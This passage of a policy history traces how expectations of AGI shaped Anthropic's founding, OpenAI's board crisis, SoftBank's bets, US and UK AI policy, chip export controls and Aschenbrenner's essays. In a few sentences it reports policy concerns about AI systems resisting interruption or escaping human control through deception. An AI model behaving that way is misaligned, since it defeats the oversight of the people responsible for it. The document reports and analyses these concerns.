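Dario Amodei, who had led the research behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI researchers, including Kaplan and McCandlish. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that AI might soon become extremely powerful and that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably safe. It also argued that researchers could study some of the dangers only in the largest models, which meant that Anthropic had to build the kind of system its founders worried about.

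Anthropic's founders had also lost confidence in how OpenAI's leaders were handling the technology, so a dispute between colleagues may explain their departure just as well as their expectation of AGI does. The expectation of AGI better explains who funded the company. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind to press for safety, led the first investment round of $124 million in May 2021. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to effective altruism and later convicted of fraud, led the $580 million round in April 2022. Google and Amazon, which wanted a large customer for their data centres, promised several billion dollars in 2023.

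Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. This status gives the purpose limited protection, because shareholders can usually replace directors who favor it too often. To protect it further, Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023. The trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect one director at first and, over several years, a majority of the board. A large enough majority of ordinary shareholders can still change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

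The design was more cautious than OpenAI's, where a nonprofit board had full control from the beginning. It gave investors time to get used to the trustees and a way out if they seriously objected, but these protections make it less certain that the trustees would prevail over investors in a crisis. Two months later, OpenAI's directors used their stronger powers to fire chief executive Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days under pressure from employees and investors.

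### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the right to dismiss him, and their legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft had no vote. Altman returned as chief executive five days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The people involved disagree about what Altman had done. Helen Toner, a director who studied AI policy, testified that there was "a pattern of behavior" and "no one single cause", Newsday reported. She traced the decision to concerns brought to her by Sutskever, who had spent about a year gathering evidence and had written a 52-page document. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year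 gathering proof* (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified to Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes Altman's reply that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear explanation, according to Wired's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. In March 2024, a law firm hired by the new board to investigate concluded that the old directors had acted within their powers and had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused his dismissal.

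The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a board would stop a dangerous project because it expected AGI. It is better evidence about the rule that was supposed to let the board do so. Under that rule the directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they had no way to replace the staff or Microsoft's computers. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

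Two of the directors' actions that weekend suggest how seriously some of them took the Charter. Toner told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Reuters reported at the time that the board also asked Dario Amodei whether he would lead a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he declined. That is the closest OpenAI has come to combining with a safety-minded rival, though nobody has shown that the directors were applying the Charter's promise. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, said publicly within three days that he regretted it, and then voted to bring him back.

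### SoftBank and the singularity

Son had far more money than OpenAI's founders and was more open about his belief. In July 2016 his company, SoftBank, agreed to buy Arm, the British company whose chip designs run nearly all smartphones, for £24.3 billion (about $32 billion). He justified the purchase mainly by predicting that billions of everyday objects would soon contain connected chips, but in speeches that year he also tied it to the singularity. In Barcelona in February 2017, he predicted that a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years. (IQ scores compare people with one another, so the figure has no real meaning.) He said this expectation was why he was in a hurry to raise money and invest it.

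Son's Vision Fund had $93 billion by May 2017 and eventually almost $100 billion. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund committed $45 billion and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala $15 billion. The outside investors took less risk than Son, with roughly 60% of their share in a form that paid a fixed 7% a year, much like a loan.

Son described the fund's investments as part of an AI revolution, but most of the companies used machine learning in fairly ordinary ways. The fund put about $7.7 billion into the taxi company Uber and more into its Chinese counterpart, Didi. It backed the office-rental company WeWork, the Korean online shop Coupang and the hotel chain Oyo. It also invested $300 million in Wag, an app for hiring dog walkers, and SoftBank put $375 million into Zume, which made pizzas with robots. None of these companies was trying to build AGI.

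The fund lost about $18 billion in the year to March 2020, largely because of its investments in Uber and WeWork. WeWork had abandoned its public share offering after investors read its accounts. Coupang's stock market listing helped SoftBank make a record profit the following year. Falling technology shares then cost the two Vision Funds about $27 billion and $32 billion in successive years. WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023.

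By 2017 SoftBank had also acquired about 4.9% of Nvidia, whose GPUs were becoming the standard for training neural networks. SoftBank moved the stake, worth around $4 billion, to its Vision Fund. Nvidia's share price halved in late 2018, when demand from cryptocurrency miners collapsed, and the fund sold the whole stake in January 2019 for about $3.6 billion. Keeping it would have been hard to defend to investors at the time. At the end of 2023, the same stake was worth nearly $60 billion.

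Son still believed in a singularity when he sold. But he couldn't tell from a 30-year forecast which company would profit most, what its shares were worth that winter, or whether a taxi firm or a chipmaker was the better route to superintelligence. In September 2020 he agreed to sell Arm, which he had linked to the singularity, to Nvidia for $40 billion, more than half of it in Nvidia shares. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union opposed the sale, and the two companies abandoned it in February 2022. When Arm listed on the stock market in September 2023, at a value of about $54 billion, SoftBank still owned 90% of it.

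## How the argument reached governments, 2016 to 2023

In October 2016, President Obama's White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which officials from 20 departments and agencies had worked on. The report summarised Good's argument for an intelligence explosion fairly and concluded that fears of superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". By the end of 2023, President Biden had ordered companies to report their largest training runs, and 28 countries had signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm from AI.

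The council's main reason in 2016 was that it agreed with most experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away. It also recalled the field's long history of overly optimistic predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The council doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely or even possible, since machines might keep improving gradually after passing human ability.

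Its other reason, which did not depend on a date, was that the right policies for the near future were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, it said, the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund some research on later ones. If the council was right, an official's belief in a singularity could not change a decision. The argument works for measures that are worth taking anyway, such as making software secure, but not for measures that are useful mainly if much more capable systems are on the way, such as a duty to report models larger than any yet built.

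The council had heard the opposing case. The White House had held public workshops, including one on safety and control, and received 161 written comments. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published a selection as *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Bostrom's institute at Oxford asked for research on four problems, including how to keep a machine from resisting interruption. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, told officials how Good had tried to put a price on an ultraintelligent machine, using the economist John Maynard Keynes as a benchmark. The main American society of AI researchers answered that most people in the field were sceptical about superintelligence. Obama told *Wired* that he had spoken to people like Musk and saw some prudence in watching for signs of general intelligence, but he had asked his national security team to worry more about nearer threats.

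MIRI called the result "very promising", because the council had at least recommended research on long-term problems. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) was less satisfied. He thought AI would matter far more than mobile computing, to which the council had compared it, and suspected that the council's staff knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

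People who expected AGI also disagreed about regulation. Altman had asked for it in 2015, but Hassabis told the BBC that it was "much too early". In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) replied to such remarks by arguing that governments already had an AI policy, made up of research grants, drone rules and patent law, and might as well make it deliberately.

### Think tanks and fellows

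Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge gave the argument academic standing. Bostrom had run the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005, and in 2012 Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees, a member of the House of Lords. In Washington the argument spread mainly through money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. Most of its funds came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

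| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55 million | Launch, over five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | General support, over three years |
| January 2022 | 15 policy fellows and some of their hosts | $2.9 million | Training and placements |
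| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | At the discretion of RAND's president |

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the foundation's reasons for starting CSET, a think tank at Georgetown. Its staff feared accidents with advanced AI and unintended effects such as an arms race. They thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make those risks much worse. They also worried that the grant might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run Yudkowsky's institute until 2015, investigated the grant and later recommended the first gift to RAND.

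CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had headed the research agency of the US intelligence services and sat on the National Security Commission on AI. Open Philanthropy thought he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. When Biden took office in 2021, Matheny moved to a senior White House post on technology and national security. Ben Buchanan, a CSET fellow, also joined the White House and became its special adviser on AI in 2023.

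The foundation also paid for people to work directly in government. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists 15 fellows in AI or biosecurity policy, at an average cost of about $190,000, including training and other expenses. Five went to work in government, for Senator Martin Heinrich, a Senate subcommittee, the Pentagon's policy staff, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency. The other ten went to think tanks and similar organisations, including CSET. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then ran similar placements, with Open Philanthropy as its first funder.

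Politico examined the network in October 2023 and found that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping the majority leader plan AI legislation, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

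### RAND and the charge of capture

Matheny became president of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, in July 2022. The following year, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in two gifts and let him decide how to spend it. It cited his earlier work at CSET and the White House as its reason for the first gift. The second, described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, came in the same month as Biden's executive order on AI.

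RAND helped write that order. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts, particularly for section 4, on reporting and safety tests, but a RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded details in a letter to Matheny. He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations from *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, which Alstott (2023) had presented to a Senate subcommittee on RAND's behalf six weeks before Biden signed the order.

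The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND may already have been advising the White House by then, so Alstott could have been recommending measures he knew officials favoured. But two of the three witnesses that day came from RAND and CSET, according to *Senate Hearing 118-136* (U.S. Senate, 2023), so senators and the White House were hearing from the same small group.

Critics drew different conclusions from these connections. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused the AI industry of placing its own staff in Congress to write the laws that would govern it. Some of Politico's sources feared that talk of distant dangers would crowd out rules that tech companies would dislike now. Cruz, by contrast, complained that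 the order would regulate AI far too heavily and protect established companies from competition. *Conjuring the End*, by the political theorist Elke Schwarz, argues more broadly that prophecies of doom and of salvation both make AI seem inevitable, which raises the value of AI companies and gives their investors more political power.

Cruz's letter contains errors that exaggerate the case. It calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although the foundation's money came mostly from Facebook shares. It also lists Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. But he was still a trustee when Biden signed the order. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The people who paid for the advice therefore had ties to companies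 the order would affect.

Horizon answers that its fellowships are "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it does not select fellows for their opinions. Its supporters say it brings technical knowledge to offices that need it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes how far lawmakers fell behind on social media and the gig economy. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, every fellow who has finished the programme has stayed in policy or public service. This can be seen as a lasting gain in expertise or lasting influence.

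Matheny (2023) told senators that RAND's safeguards include reviewing its research rigorously and disclosing who paid for what it publishes. But those disclosures don't cover a draft that RAND's staff send privately to the White House, so readers of the order could not have learned from them who had helped to write section 4.

The fellowships were legal because, as Lazzaro explains, a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress and federal agencies. They also cost far less than ordinary lobbying. Five of the largest American technology companies, Microsoft and Meta among them, together put almost $69 million into federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times what Open Philanthropy committed to that year's fellows. A fellow who drafts a senator's questions may have as much influence as several lobbyists, but the results in Congress were meagre. Congress did not pass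 Blumenthal's licensing plan, and when the senators' group published its own proposals in May 2024, the most prominent was to spend $32 billion a year on research.

### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

In Britain, the appointment of Ian Hogarth did more to bring the argument into government than years of academic papers. Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI companies, published an essay in the *Financial Times* on 13 April 2023 that called for a slower race to "God-like AI". He used the term for a superintelligent machine that learns without supervision and can transform the world around it. He wrote that a few companies were trying to build one with almost no democratic oversight, and suggested that governments confine the most dangerous research to one highly secure facility, which he called the Island.

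On 18 June Rishi Sunak's government made Hogarth chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built such models. When ministers announced the taskforce in April, they talked mostly about giving Britain its own capability in large AI models and getting businesses to use them. Hogarth turned it into an organisation that tests models for dangers. The advisers he recruited included Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had become worried that AI could cause human extinction, and Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions. He brought in researchers from Oxford and Cambridge. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

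A chair who wanted a British competitor to ChatGPT would probably have spent the money on building models, so the expectation of superintelligence seems to have changed what the taskforce did, but not whether it existed. Sunak had other reasons to listen. He had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May, and the statement they issued afterwards mentioned "existential threats". He also wanted Britain to matter in a field where the United States and China had nearly all the large companies. His government did not build the Island or change the law, and it left existing regulators to oversee AI in their own areas.

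### The chip controls of October 2022

The export controls that the US Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022 are the hardest test of whether singularitarian ideas changed a major decision. Unlike the fellows and taskforces, which cost governments very little, the controls lost American companies a great deal of business in China.

The department required a licence to sell China any chip that met two thresholds, and it would usually refuse to grant one. The first threshold was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which the A100 just reached. The rule also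 covered parts for Chinese supercomputers, equipment for making advanced processors and memory, and Americans who worked in advanced Chinese chip factories.

The department gave military and human rights grounds. It said China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make military decisions faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous military systems. It also cited surveillance, but did not give AGI as a reason.

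Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already made the case in a speech on 16 September. He said the United States had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips because so much other technology depends on them.

A singularitarian would have had a further reason to want the largest possible lead, which is that a small lead could become overwhelming. In the simple model of feedback used earlier, suppose that a rival is always six months behind. If progress is exponential (p = 1), the leader's systems stay about 1.3 times as capable as the rival's. If progress feeds on itself more strongly (p = 2), they are 1.5 times as capable after one year and 6 times as capable shortly before the end of the second.

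People who knew this argument were close to the decision. Tarun Chhabra, who ran the technology staff of the National Security Council, and his colleague Saif Khan had both been fellows at CSET, where Khan had studied the chip supply chain and recommended that democracies jointly restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. The timing is also consistent with the argument having influenced the decision, since the department singled out the chips used to train large models, and how fast they could work together, nearly two months before ChatGPT made such models famous.

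Most of the rule makes sense without AGI, though. Washington had blocked sales of Intel processors to Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015 because it believed they did nuclear weapons research. The Trump administration had restricted the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which treated AGI only as a contingency, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a lead of at least two generations. The rule's supercomputer limits were based on 64-bit and 32-bit calculations. Physicists need 64-bit precision to simulate nuclear explosions, while companies mostly train AI models at 16 bits or fewer. Link speed between chips matters for supercomputers as well as for language models.

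Officials also left a gap that someone expecting a decisive race within a few years would have found hard to accept. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower links to other chips, at 400 gigabytes per second. The department took a year to close the gap, and Chinese companies could still rent the better chips in other countries. Bureaucratic slowness may explain some of this.

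Officials' later statements do not settle the question. Matheny told senators in April 2023 that new cyber weapons and bioweapons kept him up at night, and that they would most likely come from AI that an adversary had stolen from the United States or built with American chips (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He had left the White House three months before the rule came out. When the Commerce Department tightened the controls in October 2023, it again cited military planning, electronic warfare and surveillance. Buchanan went much further in a *New York Times* podcast in March 2025. He expected systems that fit the term AGI, probably during Trump's presidency, and thought that leading in them was fundamental to national security. By then he had seen two more years of rapid progress, so the interview is poor evidence of what he believed in 2022.

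Ordinary military rivalry therefore explains the rule better, because it accounts for the stated grounds, the earlier controls and the parts that have little to do with AI. An administration with no interest in AGI would probably have issued something similar. The expectation of very powerful AI may have influenced the focus on training chips and how large a lead Sullivan wanted. If former CSET staff did help shape the policy, they contributed to the pursuit of technological superiority that CSET's main funder had warned against in 2019.

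### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

By the spring of 2023, officials could try ChatGPT and GPT-4 for themselves. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers to humanity, published a letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Musk and thousands of others signed it, but no major laboratory paused.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no specific measures. Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers, signed it, as did Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. In 2016 the White House could cite a consensus of experts against worrying about such dangers, but now the most cited researcher in the field and the heads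 of three leading laboratories were asking officials to take them seriously.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded on 12 June. He said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on the level of nuclear war, and that "We must take those warnings seriously". Fisher and Severini object that he presented the statement as the settled view of experts, when experts disagreed about whether AGI would transform society at all, let alone destroy it. Guterres was launching a paper on lies and hatred online, and he added that AI must not distract people from the harm digital technology was already doing. He liked the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy, but only member states could create it. In October he appointed a 39-member advisory body, which could recommend rules but not impose them.

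Sunak held his AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Good had broken codes during the war. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The signatories mentioned the difficulty of keeping such models in line with human intentions, which had been a specialist concern of Yudkowsky and Bostrom ten years earlier. They also mentioned bias, privacy and disinformation, so a government could sign without believing in superintelligence. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

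| Date in 2023 | Measure | What the parties agreed or had to do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | White House commitments | Seven companies promised to test their models before release and share information about risks | No |
| 26 October | UN advisory body | Members would study how to govern AI and make recommendations | No |
| 30 October | US executive order | Developers had to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests | Yes |
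| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU promised to cooperate on understanding the risks | No |
| 2 November | Bletchley testing agreement | Governments and companies would work together on tests | No |

### A threshold of 10^26 operations

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them as well.

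No company was known to have trained a model that large. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. An Nvidia H100, the best training chip of the time, can do about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. With 10,000 such chips, a company would have needed

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

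or a little over nine months. The order also covered companies that planned such a model, so officials would hear about it before it existed.

The argument of 2016 did not allow for a measure of this kind. Regulators usually start from what a product does or whom it has hurt, but the order applied to a model because of its size, on the assumption that more computing would bring abilities nobody had seen yet. OpenAI's scaling research and GPT-4 gave that assumption some support. The order named three dangers such models might pose. Two of them, help with weapons of mass destruction and powerful cyberattacks, would worry any defence official. The third, a model that escapes human control through deception, comes from the literature on superintelligence.

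Biden's advisers had several reasons to act, including public excitement about ChatGPT and pressure from Congress. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had also found plenty to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. But the order set its threshold above every known model and included a clause on human control. Both choices are hard to explain unless some of the people who wrote the order took the argument seriously, so the expectation of much more powerful AI probably changed this decision.

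The order imposed a modest reporting requirement. A company above the threshold had to tell the government what it was training, how it protected the model from theft and what its safety tests had found. It did not need permission to continue, and the order set no consequences for poor test results. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By public estimates, no company had by then released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

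## Superintelligence as a race between states, 2024 and 2025

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the idea of an intelligence explosion to argue that the United States had to build superintelligence before China did, and that the government would have to take charge of the work. Five months later an official commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, but Congress did not create one. The Trump administration adopted the language of a race in 2025, but its chief adviser on AI rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, which was Aschenbrenner's main reason for urgency.

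The argument is that if AI speeds up AI research, a six-month lead could become overwhelming. A government that believes this has a reason to hurry, even if it would prefer everyone to go slowly.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak.

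In his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of "effective compute". This is the amount of computing power used to train a model, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A method that gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power counts the same as ten times as many chips. He estimated that hardware and algorithms had each been adding about half an order of magnitude a year, which is roughly a threefold increase. Orders of magnitude add up, so over four years the trend gives

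(0.5 + 0.5) × 4 = 4 orders of magnitude, or a 10,000-fold increase

His full estimates, in orders of magnitude, are slightly different:

| Source of growth | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 3.5 to 4 | about 2, perhaps 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

The best guess, five, is ten times what the trend would give. To reach it, algorithms would have to improve faster than usual, or a company would have to build a training cluster costing around $100 billion by the end of 2027.

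Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which he could not measure on the same scale as the other two. It covers methods that let a model use abilities it already has, for example by having it reason step by step, use a computer, or work on one problem for weeks. He expected these methods to turn chatbots into something like remote employees.

He then used computing power to predict ability. He judged GPT-2 about as capable as a preschooler and GPT-4 about as capable as a smart high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of the same size should produce a model that could match an expert with a doctorate. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the job of an AI researcher, which was how he defined AGI.

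This conversion is much weaker than the arithmetic before it. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and McCandlish's team published in 2020, five orders of magnitude more compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 44%, but no formula links that error to the ability to do a job. Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison with schoolchildren was flawed. He also saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall because developers were running out of internet text to train on.

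### From automated researchers to a government project

The second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and quantifies his argument. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available in about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory when he wrote. He assumed that a million times more research effort would make algorithms improve only ten times as fast. Even at that rate, a decade of progress, or another five orders of magnitude, would take a year.

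The assumption leaves a lot of room for diminishing returns. Ten is the sixth root of a million, so the conclusion would still hold if the speed of research rose far more slowly than the effort. The conclusion is much more sensitive to two other conditions.

One condition is that AI does nearly all of the work. If AI did 70% of it instantly and people did the remaining 30% at their usual pace, research would go only 3.3 times as fast. Aschenbrenner accepted this and thought that the last, hardest parts might delay the intelligence explosion by a couple of years. The other condition is that the new AI researchers have enough computing power for their experiments, because the supply of chips would not grow a million-fold along with them. Aschenbrenner replied that they would waste much less computing power than people do. People at the laboratories had told him that most projects could use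 three to ten times less by avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well. He also reported the best objection he had heard, from his friend James Bradbury, that tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning yet contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories, so adding researchers may not help much without more chips.

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argued that the intelligence explosion required government control. He thought superintelligence would make existing arsenals obsolete, so a lead of months might decide a war. He argued that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that theft would erase the country's lead. He also thought no chief executive should command such power. He wanted the leading country to be able to use some of its lead to work on safety, which competing companies could not do unless they coordinated. He expected a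 government project by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing, with the laboratories "voluntarily" merging.

He called this a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also wrote that the government project was "the only sane" option and that it would be better to start early than late. The case for the project depends mostly on the intelligence explosion. Theft is a problem at any speed of progress, but a government can protect valuable software without merging the companies that write it. The government would need to run the work itself only if a few months could decide the outcome.

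Aschenbrenner's forecasts of what models could do have held up well. In 2024 the best model got about 60% on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, and he expected models to master it within a generation or two. OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% that December. By late 2026, agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But much of the early improvement came from unhobbling, the part he could not measure. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, did worse on hard mathematics than smaller OpenAI models trained to reason at length.

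His account of the race has proved less accurate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that nearly matched OpenAI's best public one, and published a description of its methods. Keeping secrets at the San Francisco laboratories would not have prevented this release. By December 2026 no government had taken over a laboratory, although the dates he gave for this had not yet passed.

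### Readers and investors

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essays speculative but useful as a synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were discussing. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the case for AGI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Ivanka Trump recommended the series on X in September, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson interviewed Aschenbrenner at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab the same month.

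Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. He had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI. According to Every, the firm's anchor investors were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The essays advertised the firm, and his investments would pay off if others came to share his expectations. The essays are still good evidence of what he believed, because he was investing on the same forecast.

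The clearest sign of Aschenbrenner's influence in Washington was *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 study of how to protect a national programme from spies and saboteurs. It credits his "influential manifesto" with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence to the mainstream, but adds that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. Altman had used the same comparison in his 2015 email to Musk. An official who talked about a Manhattan Project after June 2024 could therefore have got the phrase from Aschenbrenner or from other people in the industry.

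### The commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and the leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members. On 19 November 2024 it published its annual report. The top recommendation was for Congress to create and pay for a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, that would race to acquire AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

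*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC chapter that contains the recommendation, defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people at all cognitive work and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so Congress could not have told when the programme had succeeded.

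The chapter gives little evidence of a race. It describes large Chinese investments in AI, but concludes that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cites an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and a statement by Alibaba's chairman that Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". But Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that AGI appears only in the sections recommending that the United States pursue it, and that the commissioners offered no evidence that China was racing to build it. It also lists basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

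China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 sets targets for industry and research but none for superintelligence. Obsolete also reprints a comment by the writer Gwern, who summarises reports from the physicist Steve Hsu's meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in technology, but he found no Chinese Manhattan Project and encountered a widespread assumption that China could copy any breakthrough a few years later. This evidence is secondhand, covers one set of meetings and predates R1, but it is more direct evidence about Chinese intentions towards AGI than the commissioners gave.

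Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, defended it on other grounds. According to Axios (2025), he had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. When asked whether people could lose control of AGI, he acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. His argument requires only a powerful technology and a rival, not an intelligence explosion, and he did not mention Aschenbrenner. Still, the commissioners could have asked for more AI research in general, as other advisory bodies had, but they named AGI as the goal, so the expectation of AGI was at least a stated reason for their recommendation.

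Congress was busy with the budget early in 2025 and ended the year without creating or funding the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI, although it did order the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a computing platform for AI in science, called the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. He wanted it to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials, a much more conventional aim than AGI.

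### Biden's memorandum and Buchanan's account

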